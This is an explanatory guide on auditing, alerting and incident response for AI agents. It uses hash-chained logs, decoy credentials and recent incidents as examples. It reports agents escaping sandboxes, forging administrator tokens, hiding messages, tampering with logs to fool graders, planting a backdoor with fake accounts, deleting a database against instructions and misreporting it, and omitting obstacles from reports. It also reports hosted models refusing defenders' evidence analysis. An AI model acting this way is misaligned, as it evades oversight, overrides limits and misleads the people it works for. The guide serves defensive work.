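The payment company's log is a better record of the refund. The company's system moved the money and wrote the log entry, and the agent can use its token to request refunds but not to edit the log. In general, the business should rely on the log of the system the agent acted on, and keep a copy where the agent has no permission to write.

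A log in a safe place doesn't help much if the agent supplies its contents, because the agent can supply false entries. A log that the other system writes is also vulnerable if the agent can become that system's administrator, as OpenAI's agents did on the Artifactory server in June 2026. The system therefore has to send a copy of the log quickly to an outside account with different credentials.

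*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* uses a strict version of this arrangement. Its agents' environment can send entries to an isolated, append-only log, but the agents can't read or change earlier entries. Blocking reading is sensible because logs often contain credentials by accident, and an agent that can read the log might learn which of its actions attract attention.

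Somebody, perhaps the shop's IT contractor, still has administrative control of the log. A hash chain lets others check whether that person, or an intruder using their account, has altered the log.

### A hash chain with three records

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

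Here r_i is the i-th record, h_i is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Suppose the shop's log holds three refunds. A toy hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds 13 times the refund in pounds, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed number, 100.

| Record | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 | £60 | 7 × 100 + 13 × 60 = 1,480 | h_1 = 480 |
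| r_2 | £25 | 7 × 480 + 13 × 25 = 3,685 | h_2 = 685 |
| r_3 | £40 | 7 × 685 + 13 × 40 = 5,315 | h_3 = 315 |

Now someone changes the second refund from £25 to £250. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 610 for the second record, but the log still has 685. The forger can replace 685 with 610, but then the third fingerprint comes out as 790, while the log has 315. The forger has to replace that as well, along with every later fingerprint in the log.

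If the forger does all of this, the fingerprints become 480, 610 and 790, and the log is consistent again. The shop can then detect the change only if somebody else kept a copy of the original last fingerprint, 315. So the shop might have its software email the latest fingerprint to the accountant every evening. That one number is enough to check every record up to that point.

The toy function is far too weak for real use, because changing the second refund to £1,025 would give 685 again and nobody would notice. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces fingerprints of 256 binary digits and is designed so that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint.

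Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much protection each layer of their recorder adds. They edited, deleted, reordered or forked entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 records. A fork is a second, internally consistent version of the log, like the forger's 480, 610, 790.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | The same, with fingerprints published elsewhere |
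|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each record in this recorder carries the fingerprint of the one before it. This chain missed tampering at one position in ten, the last record, because no later record carried its fingerprint. Adding a joint fingerprint for every 100 records allowed the recorder to detect tampering there too. The recorder raised no false alarms.

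The bottom row matters most because an intruder with full control of the log could edit a record and then rewrite everything after it, which amounts to a fork. Without an outside copy, the recorder caught no forks. The 100% detection rate for sealed batches therefore applies only to forgers who don't rewrite the later records.

### What a hash chain can't prove

Anyone with a trusted copy of the last fingerprint in a hash chain can use it to prove that nobody has changed, removed or rearranged the earlier records since the copy was made. The records may still have been false when they were written. For example, if the agent's software writes "approved by Dana" when Dana never saw the request, the chain preserves that false statement. Every entry written after an intruder takes over the logging machine is also suspect.

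The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. If the agent sends refunds without going through the recorder, the chain remains valid but doesn't include them. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals.

Two measures reduce this problem. The first is to leave the agent only one route to the outside. NIST, NSA and CISA advise routing any network access that an agent needs through a monitored gateway. The second is to compare the log with the records of the systems that receive the agent's calls. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, proposes testing this while deliberately restarting components and causing outages. Its target is a 100% match, and it would treat any gap as a defect. It reports no results so far, but the shop can use the same idea. If the payment company lists 41 refunds for October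 and the shop's records contain 40, one refund needs explaining. Businesses can also build alert rules on this comparison.

### What it costs

The full recorder needs little computing time or storage. In tests on artificial workloads, it typically took about 48 millionths of a second per record, and each record occupied 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. For the shop's 20,000 calls a day, that is about one second of computing and 10 megabytes of storage. A replay of five real coding-agent runs also showed a small overhead, but the runs contained only 38 events in total.

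Keeping the full text takes more space. If each call involves 40 kilobytes of text, the shop collects about 800 megabytes a day, or 292 gigabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, a year's worth costs about $6 a month. The larger cost is probably the staff time needed to set up the fields, keep the identifiers consistent across suppliers and check that no recording has stopped unnoticed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the links showing which data influenced which action as the most expensive part to record and search at scale.

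Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing fingerprints on a public blockchain costs $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. The shop would pay about 46 cents a day at the lower rate. According to the same researchers, a hash chain on storage that permits no overwriting is enough for a company's internal audits, so the shop doesn't need a public blockchain. A public blockchain becomes useful when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the fingerprints.

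### Privacy and how long to keep records

Full prompts and emails are the most useful records for an investigator but also the most harmful if leaked, so a business can store them separately from the rest. In the Bindschaedler design, the main log holds times, tool names and fingerprints, while the text is stored elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each record. An auditor who needs three records out of a thousand receives only three keys. The protection fails if a court orders the business to hand over the master key from which the software derives the others.

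Separate keys also help with deletion, because a business can make a customer's text unreadable by destroying the keys, without breaking the chain. It also has to destroy the key for the whole batch, because the software can use it to recreate the individual keys. It is not settled whether this counts as deletion under European data protection law, partly because the remaining times and tool names may still identify somebody.

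How long a business should keep the records depends on how late it might notice a problem. Saul advises keeping them for at least the average time to detection. That seems too short, since some incidents will take much longer than average to detect, and those are likely to be the hardest to reconstruct from memory. OpenAI's agents used a stranger's token on 13 May 2026, and the company's investigation began on 19 July. A log kept for 30 days would have lost the 13 May entries by the middle of June.

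The shop might reasonably keep the short records for a year or more and the full text for about three months, and stop all deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. But data protection law allows a business to keep personal data only as long as it needs them.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The companies that make these systems, and the businesses that use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. The Act gives little detail about what the logs must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act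 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that refunds deposits for bicycle repairs is almost certainly not high-risk. If Dana also used it to rank applicants for a mechanic's job, it probably would be high-risk, and the shop would then have to keep the logs for six months.

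## Getting an alert to someone who acts on it

The bicycle shop could keep every record described so far and still first hear of a theft from an angry customer, because nobody reads 20,000 log entries a day. The shop needs software that picks out the suspicious entries and alerts a person who can stop the agent.

### From the first event to the stop

Suppose a thief has stolen the shop's payment token. At 09:00 on a Sunday, the thief starts sending refunds of £60, one a minute, to accomplices' cards. The shop rarely refunds more than two deposits in an hour, so a rule flags the fifth refund at 09:04. The alerting software finds another recent flag on the same token, from 08:58, when someone tried the token from an unfamiliar network. It combines the two flags into one alert and rates it severe, because money is leaving and the shop may not get it back. At 09:05 it rings Dana's phone. Dana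 looks at the refunds, decides by 09:13 that they are wrong, and revokes the token by 09:15.

By then the thief has sent 15 refunds. The loss is the rate of harm multiplied by the sum of the delays in flagging, paging, deciding and stopping:

£60 a minute × (4 + 1 + 8 + 2) minutes = £900

This is crude, since harm seldom occurs at a steady rate, but it shows that saving a minute on the decision reduces harm as much as saving a minute on detection. Dana's eight minutes depend on how much explanation the alert includes. In a larger company, the time would also depend on whether the person on call is allowed to act without asking a manager.

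### Who noticed in recent cases

WorkOS sells sign-in systems to software companies. In October 2026 an AI agent got into one of its internal sales tools, which was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first access to 25 October and the bulk copying of customer records to 30 October. That day an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and staff traced the queries back to the sales tool, but the copying had already finished.

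The time to notice was therefore five days. An alert on 25 October could have prevented the bulk copying, while a faster alert on 30 October would have protected only the records the agent had not yet reached.

The agent's operator was no quicker to detect the intrusion. WorkOS's first announcement, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), went out on 2 November, when WorkOS knew that the intruder had used an AI attack framework but not who had run it. Some time between 3 and 5 November, a security researcher came forward and said that an agent built with ARTEX had escaped from a test. If the researcher learned of the intrusion from the announcement, they took at least eight days to find out, but they may have known earlier and hesitated to come forward. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) points out that the claim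 of an escape comes from the researcher, as relayed by WorkOS, and that nobody has explained how the escape happened.

An outsider probably also raised the first objection in a July 2026 case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into the software, and that when challenged, it used a fake second account to vouch for itself and rewrote Git history, the record of changes to the code. The institute's October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that the agent used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, so the maintainer presumably raised the challenge.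 The institute says no harm resulted. A maintainer has only the submitted code to go on, whereas an operator can read the agent's transcript and might have caught the attempt sooner by reading it during those 34 hours.

David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described a much faster attack on CNN in November 2026. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) summarises his account of a breach at an unnamed customer. In 14 minutes, more than 30 types of agents probed the company's systems, used valid credentials, got past two-factor authentication through a flaw in the company's application, copied data and encrypted the entire file system. The company noticed after about four and a half hours, when systems produced errors and restarted and staff saw an outage. The summary's source, International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed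 Time'* (2026), notes that nobody has independently verified the account, so the timings are best treated as a plausible test case.

An agent can also delete data without any intruder being involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, wrote that Replit's coding agent had deleted his project's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The agent had permission to use the database throughout, so a check for stolen credentials would have found nothing.

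| Case | Who noticed | Signal | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Security signals sorted by AI | Probably about two days after the first secrets left |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | An employee | Heavy use of a connected system | Five days after the first access, and after the bulk copying |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Probably the project's maintainer | The submitted code | Unclear; the attempt lasted 34 hours |
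| Kennedy's customer, reported November 2026 | Staff | Errors, restarts and an outage | About four and a half hours |
| SaaStr, July 2025 | The owner | Missing data | Unclear |

Only Hugging Face's discovery began with a system built to detect intrusions. At WorkOS, SaaStr and Kennedy's customer, people noticed a side effect, such as load, missing data or an outage. An agent that slowly read a few hundred records and left everything running would have given them much less to notice. Such a case would probably be missing from the table, because people can only write about incidents that someone has noticed.

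### Industry figures on time to notice

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025*, an annual summary of the firm's investigations, reports that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 were discovered a median of 11 days after the attacker first got in. Most victims (57%) first learned of the intrusion from someone outside their organization. Of all victims, 43% heard from a third party, such as the police or a security company, and 14% heard from the attackers, usually in a ransom demand. The median time to discovery was 10 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 26 days when a third party told them.

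These figures are two years old and cover only Mandiant's own cases, which are skewed towards serious intrusions at organisations that can afford to hire it. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the true median is probably longer. The figures describe break-ins to company networks, and AI providers don't appear to publish anything comparable about misused accounts.

CrowdStrike, a security company, found that attackers in criminal intrusions took an average of 29 minutes to move on from the first machine, according to a blog post by Pondurance, another security company, which cites CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report. This "breakout time" measures the attackers' speed, whether or not anyone has noticed them, though people sometimes quote such figures as detection times.

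Agents can do a lot in that time. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE that an agent used by a group his company calls Vault Panda ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a slower attack in which, according to the research team Unit 42, the attacker used agents to do weeks of intrusion work in under 10 hours. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, both sell defences against such attacks, so they have some interest in publicising the most alarming examples.

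### Where the chain breaks

A rule can't flag activity it never receives. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls, but the sales tool was still on the old one. Businesses can also be wrong about how much their monitoring covers. Bot Mutiny reports that in March 2026 OpenAI said its monitor missed under 0.1% of coding-agent traffic. Outside testers later estimated that between May and July the monitor had probably missed about a tenth of the internal traffic it should have covered from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same traffic, but the gap is large. A business can check its coverage by setting off a harmless trigger in each system and seeing which alerts arrive. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that do this regularly.

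Flags are also easy to miss when nobody sees them together. Suppose an honest agent does each of five odd things on one day in 20. If the five are independent, they all fall on the same day only once in 3.2 million days. But if each flag goes to a different team, each team sees only something that happens more than once a month. Related oddities are rarely independent, as with a provider's tests, but several at once still deserve more attention than any one alone. Software can link the flags only if they share an identifier, such as a token or a run number. At WorkOS, the load showed up in one system and the intruder was in another, so people had to connect the two by hand.

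Severity should depend mainly on what the agent or credential could do next. An unexplained action by an administrator needs attention even at the weekend, while a strange request from a token that can only read opening hours can wait until Monday. OpenAI's responders correctly explained the June 2026 port sweep but still let the run continue. The company is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. That list would have covered the message board that staff saw in May and June. But OpenAI is writing it with those events in mind, and the next agent may do something that isn't on it.

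The alert then has to reach a particular person. One sent to a shared mailbox on a Saturday may wait until Monday. The bicycle shop has a worse problem, because its agent manages the mailbox. The agent may file the alert away as routine, and a thief with the mail token can delete it. The alert should go to Dana's phone through a service the agent has no credentials for.

If Dana doesn't answer, the software should call someone else, such as the IT contractor. If each of them answers nine calls out of ten, and they miss calls for unrelated reasons, about one alert in a hundred will reach neither of them.

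The person who answers the alert also needs permission to stop the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem of the Hugging Face breach recommends naming a human owner for each agent and granting in advance the authority to shut it down, according to one of its authors, writing for SANS, a security training organisation. This could be one sentence in the contractor's agreement, saying that the contractor may revoke any of the agent's credentials at any hour without asking, and will not be blamed if the alarm was false. People who fear blame will wait until they are sure the alarm is real.

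An agent can be hard to stop even after someone has decided to stop it. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test entirely the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down, but OpenAI then found another version with a little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. Revoking credentials wouldn't have been enough either, because on 19 July agents using a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials.

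OpenAI is building a tool that can halt work by model, task or type of run. A smaller business can learn a lot from a drill in which it stops its agent, times how long that takes, and checks whether anything is still running.

### Fixed limits and unusual behaviour

The shop's refund rule is a fixed limit. Fixed limits suit actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions, bulk exports and messages to strangers. They work from the first day because they need no history, and they can block an action as well as raise an alert. They work best in the system that carries out the action, because an agent may be able to change a limit in its own software.

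WorkOS's sales tool did not limit the rate of requests. WorkOS says on its website that at least 3,000 companies use its services. If the tool had been limited to 100 companies' records an hour, copying 3,000 would have taken 30 hours, and the employee who noticed the load might have interrupted the copying early. Fixed limits don't stop a thief who stays below them, and they cover only the actions somebody thought to limit.

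An alert for unusual behaviour can catch actions that nobody thought to list. The shop's agent reads mail, looks up repairs, writes replies and refunds deposits. If it opens the payroll file for the first time, that is worth an alert, even though no rule mentions payroll. Such alerts work well for an agent with a narrow job. A first use means much less for a coding agent, which may run new commands every day.

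The comparison also needs a realistic baseline of normal activity. A new model version may do the same job differently and set off many alerts on the day of the upgrade. Rules designed around one person at a keyboard can miss an intruder that divides the work among many short-lived agents. The post-mortem that SANS describes recommends tuning detection to such bursts of parallel activity.

### Decoy credentials

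A decoy credential is a key or password that no legitimate process has a reason to use. The shop could create a second payment token with no permissions, save it beside the real one under a name like "refunds-backup", and have the payment company or a monitoring service ring Dana if anyone tries it. A thief gains nothing from the decoy because it has no permissions. It can also catch the shop's own agent if the agent starts trying credentials it finds, as OpenAI's agents did.

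A decoy gives few false alarms, which makes it valuable when real thefts are rare. The false alarms that do occur may come from a security scanner that tests every key it finds or a new employee who picks the wrong key. The shop should exclude its own scanners by name and investigate every other alert.

The chance of catching an intruder depends on how many keys they try. If one decoy lies among 14 real keys and the intruder tries five of the 15 at random, the chance of hitting the decoy is 5/15, or 33%. With three decoys among the same 14 keys, the intruder avoids all of them with probability

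(14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.32

so the chance of catching the intruder rises to 68%. An intruder who checks every key always sets off the alarm. The agent that found 14 Hugging Face tokens in July 2026 tested them before sharing them, so one monitored decoy in that dataset would very probably have exposed it a day before the break-in.

That estimate assumes that the intruder can't tell decoys from real keys. An agent may notice that a key has never been used, or that its name is too inviting. Decoys also don't help against a thief who bought a single real key from someone else. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among its new measures but doesn't describe them, which is sensible because intruders could use the details to avoid them.

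### AI triage and checks against the real state

Hugging Face found the July intrusion by having a language model sort many weak signals. According to SANS, a language model then analyzed the logs further and identified which datasets and credentials the attacker had reached. A human team could have done the same work, but probably more slowly.

A model that reads logs also reads whatever an intruder has put in them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with message logs or printed misleading output to hide cheating from automated graders. It says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read, and it found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. But an intruder who expects a model to read the logs could try the same tactics on a business whose only log is the one the agent writes.

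The remaining kind of alert comes from comparing the agent's report with the state of the systems it used. Suppose the shop's agent reports in the evening that it answered 38 emails and changed no bookings. A separate program, with its own read-only credentials, counts the messages in the sent folder and the changes in the bookings database. If it finds 41 messages, or 12 changed bookings, it alerts Dana. The check detects the mismatch whether the cause is a thief, a bug, overreach or an incomplete report.

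Such checks matter more if agents leave things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Failing to mention a missing file is much less serious than hiding a theft, but a business that relies on the agent's summary to learn that something went wrong has a less reliable alert than it may think. A new model version can make that alert even less reliable while improving in other respects.

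Lemkin's case shows the value of checking an agent's claims directly. The agent said the data was lost, and he discovered that this was false only when he tried the restore.

This kind of comparison comes late, often at the end of a day, and covers only what somebody decided to count. It works much better for slow losses and honest mistakes than for fast attacks.

### OpenAI's rules against a 14-minute attack

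OpenAI's new paging rules apply to its own agents. The system that monitors their reasoning and actions is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced". The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

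The last rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. Under this rule, staff should also have paused the 27 June run, because they confirmed that the alert was true when they explained the port sweep.

The time allowed is counted from when the monitor surfaces the activity, and OpenAI gives no target for how soon after the action that should happen. Even if the monitor surfaces it instantly, staff who use all the time allowed might not pause an agent until 60 minutes after its first bad action. This is close to the worst case within the rules, because a severe alert may well arrive sooner than the 30-minute goal. The table applies this 60-minute delay to four attacks, three of them by outsiders whom OpenAI's rules were not meant to cover.

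| Attack | At 30 minutes | At 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's customer: 14 minutes | Over for 16 minutes | Over for 46 minutes |
| Vault Panda's agent: 1,100 commands in 58 minutes | About 570 commands run | All 1,100 run |
| Unit 42's case: under 10 hours | Up to nine and a half hours left | Up to nine hours left |
| Hugging Face: under 13 hours from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters | Up to twelve and a half hours left | Up to 12 hours left |

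The rules would work well against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the kind OpenAI wrote them for. They can't stop a 14-minute attack, and paging someone instantly would help little. A person who needs five minutes to reach a computer has nine left to understand the alert and act, and few people could do that at three in the morning. For Kennedy's customer, responding in 60 minutes would still have been far better than responding in four and a half hours, but only for limiting the consequences.

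### When only an automatic stop or prior approval helps

If an attack is likely to finish before a person can decide what to do, software has to stop it and let the person review the decision afterwards. OpenAI is working on a version of this that would terminate a test when the people paged don't respond within a short period. That period would have to be a few minutes at most to stop a 14-minute attack.

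An automatic stop makes most sense when it is cheap to undo. Suppose that wrongly pausing the shop's refunds costs £50 in delayed replies and apologies. In the Sunday theft, an automatic pause at 09:04 would have prevented the ten refunds, worth £600 in total, that were sent while the software rang and Dana decided. The pause is worth having if more than one alert in 12 is real. Alerts triggered by use of a decoy credential or a clear breach of a fixed limit are probably real often enough. Alerts triggered by a vague departure from normal behaviour often aren't, and should go to a person.

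The pause at 09:04 still comes after five refunds, totalling £300. To prevent those too, the shop needs approval before each refund. Its rules already require Dana to approve refunds above £50, but the agent's software enforces that rule, and a thief who has the token can bypass it by calling the payment company directly. Approval stops a thief only if the payment company itself refuses to pay until Dana confirms.

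Requiring approval beforehand is the only real protection against an agent that can delete a database, because the deletion may finish within seconds, before any alert can arrive. This would have suited Lemkin's case. It might not have helped Kennedy's customer, whose application asked for a second proof of identity but had a flaw that let the agents bypass it. An automatic stop when files started changing in bulk might have saved some of that customer's files, although according to Kennedy the agents had already taken the data.

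People who have to approve too many actions stop reading the requests, so some businesses give the first review to another model. In OpenAI's version, Codex's "auto-review", a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

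A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions gives much more protection if a refusal stops the agent than if the agent can keep trying. Suppose an attack needs five dangerous steps and the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions, independently each time. If the first refusal stops the agent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 attempts. If the agent can instead try 20 variations of each step, its chance of completing any one step is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, and its chance of completing all five is about 94%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a reviewer that has caught one variation will probably recognise the next. The shop should still set up the system to pause the agent and phone Dana after repeated refusals.

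## Investigating and undoing what was done

Stopping an agent or revoking a key does not undo the damage, and the intruder may still have another way in. The order of the remaining work matters because some steps destroy evidence that others need. For example, a business that rebuilds a server before copying its disk may never learn how the intruder got in.

| Step | Choice | Usually better |
|---|---|---|
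| 1. Stop the agent or key | End it or pause it | Revoke a stolen key; pause an agent on the business's own machine, because ending it may erase what it held in memory |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Copy everything or only the obvious logs | Copy whatever expires soonest, then the rest |
| 3. List what the credential could reach | Count only its own permissions or follow them further | Include every system that the first ones could open |
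| 4. Find what it did reach | Reconstruct events or assume the worst | Reconstruct where money or personal data is at stake; elsewhere assume the worst |
| 5. Remove what it left behind | Clean the system or rebuild it | Rebuild if the intruder had administrator rights |
| 6. Reverse what can be reversed | Roll everything back or only the intruder's changes | Only the intruder's changes, if the logs can separate them |
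| 7. Restore service | All at once or in stages | In stages, with permission to read before permission to act |

Some reversals have to start before step 6. A bank is more likely to recover a payment in the first hour than on the second day, so one person should call the bank while another copies the logs.

### Stopping at once or watching first

A business might watch an intruder before cutting off access, because an intruder who loses one credential may switch to another that the business hasn't found. If the business waits until it knows every credential the intruder has, it can revoke them all together. A slow human intruder may do little more harm during a few hours of watching.

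Agents make watching an intrusion much riskier, because it can spread faster than anyone watching can work out how far it has gone. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, each of which needed to be replaced and investigated.

A business can also learn a lot while it is stopping the intruder, as Hugging Face did when it retrieved the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox. If it had waited, it might have lost those logs, because agents sometimes try to remove traces of their work. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September 2026 investigation based on public material, found that these agents had tried to do so.

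The business should immediately disable any credential that can be used to make payments or to delete, send or copy data. Leaving a credential active to watch how it is used makes sense if it is a decoy, or if the business has already blocked outgoing traffic and changes to data. If the agent runs on its own machine, the business can cut the machine's network connection, pause it, and copy its memory and disk.

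### Why changing one password is not enough

An intruder can use one credential to create others. Changing the password usually leaves existing API keys working, and often the tokens of connected apps too. It also doesn't remove accounts the intruder created or scheduled tasks that run the intruder's instructions. Many agents keep a memory, a file of notes that they read at the start of each task. If an intruder adds a false note, the agent will keep reading it even after the business replaces every key.

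OpenAI's clean-up shows how much agents can leave behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods (groups of running containers) that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made. These figures cover only what the responders had found by then. OpenAI also started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

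Removing all 22 accounts would not have kept the agents out, because they could still forge administrator tokens with a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache. Anyone could read that part of the cache without signing in, and it also held the means to decrypt the key and code for forging tokens. A service accepts any token signed with the right key, so closing this route requires replacing the key and making the service reject the old one, which also invalidates the forged tokens.

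The agents had also swapped a trusted software image in the cache for one of their own. Any test machine that later fetched the image by its trusted name could have run the agents' code, even if OpenAI had changed passwords. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so.

Some of what the agents had learned may also have survived in the model itself. OpenAI's first clean-up wiped the old message board, but on 8 July agents built a new one. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. It seems plausible that this training taught them to do so, though OpenAI doesn't say that it did. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of others derived from it, and moved the stored copies of these models to restricted storage.

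After replacing credentials, a business should try the old ones and confirm that each service refuses them, as a response template from the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) recommends. Another of its templates warns against relying on new credentials alone when a machine is infected, and advises watching the affected accounts for at least 30 days. The length is somewhat arbitrary, but it would have covered the agents' return three days after OpenAI's first clean-up.

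### How Hugging Face rebuilt the intrusion

Hugging Face combined two sets of logs, according to its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents' logs from the Modal sandbox showed what the agents had tried to do, and Hugging Face's own logs, from its API and the machines and pods that process datasets, showed what had reached the platform. Investigators matched the agents' log entries to commands and then to events on the platform. They identified 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts.

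| Day in July 2026 | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face's servers and spreading |
| 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing continued access, cleaning up |

About 28% of the actions came before 11 July, when the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. Many of these earlier actions happened on other companies' systems, so Hugging Face could hardly have reconstructed them without the sandbox logs.

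The agents had also disguised much of their data by splitting it into pieces, scrambling it with a key and compressing it. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets. The investigators got the rest by reproducing the key, and were lucky that the agents had left encryption keys behind. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets found by the plain search, the other three quarters would have stayed usable.

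Hugging Face had language models build the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. This is believable, since one person spending a minute on each action would need about 294 hours, or 37 working days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* also quotes the company as calling reconstruction by hand "impractical". But Hugging Face gives no error rate for the models' work, and it published its detailed timeline two weeks after the last action. The hours probably cover only a first version that people then had to check.

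The reconstruction includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. It shows that the agents reached five datasets connected with the tests they were trying to cheat on, and no other customer content except records of search queries. The agents also had write access to source code, and one opened a pull request (a proposed change), but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. The branch had probably been deleted by then, since OpenAI says it was deleted before any merge. An investigator who checks only a repository's current state can miss such a change, so the review should include the history of deletions.

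### Evidence that the agents partly invented

Agents can leave misleading evidence without trying to deceive anyone. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* summarises a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, which describes logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text and agents repeating actions that had already succeeded. The agents had also scattered harmless code from security exercises around the network, and this code closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine.

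When responders couldn't tell the difference, they rebuilt the machine. Hugging Face replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, and the false rootkits made this take longer than expected.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, argues on the SANS website that rebuilding from clean images is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. This is good advice for restoring machines, but a clean server doesn't show whose data the intruder copied from the old one, so a business that holds personal data also needs to reconstruct the attack.

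An agent's notes, like its transcripts, need checking against other records. If the notes include "payroll database obtained", investigators can check the database's log to see whether such a query ran. Without that log, they can't tell whether the agent hallucinated its success. The post-mortem advises investigators to ignore malformed commands as noise but to examine hallucinated text closely, because in this incident it pointed to faults in the software running the agents.

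### When hosted models refuse the evidence

According to noze, the commercial models that refused to analyse Hugging Face's evidence were Claude Opus and Fable. Fortune (2026) also reports that they were Anthropic's. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the work evidently did not need a model near the frontier.

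The providers had a reasonable case for refusing. Decoding a malicious program helps an investigator understand it, but it also helps an attacker repair it, and both may send the same request. An attacker can easily claim to be the victim, so a filter that accepted any plausible story would fail to stop attackers who made one up. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures".

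The best objection is that attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, so refusals deny them only the extra ability of the hosted models while slowing defenders down in an emergency. David Bianco of the security company Cisco Talos calls this delay a "safety penalty" (*The safety penalty*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions will also push customers towards Chinese models. But the hosted models' extra ability may be considerable, as OpenAI's agents showed in July with their safeguards reduced.

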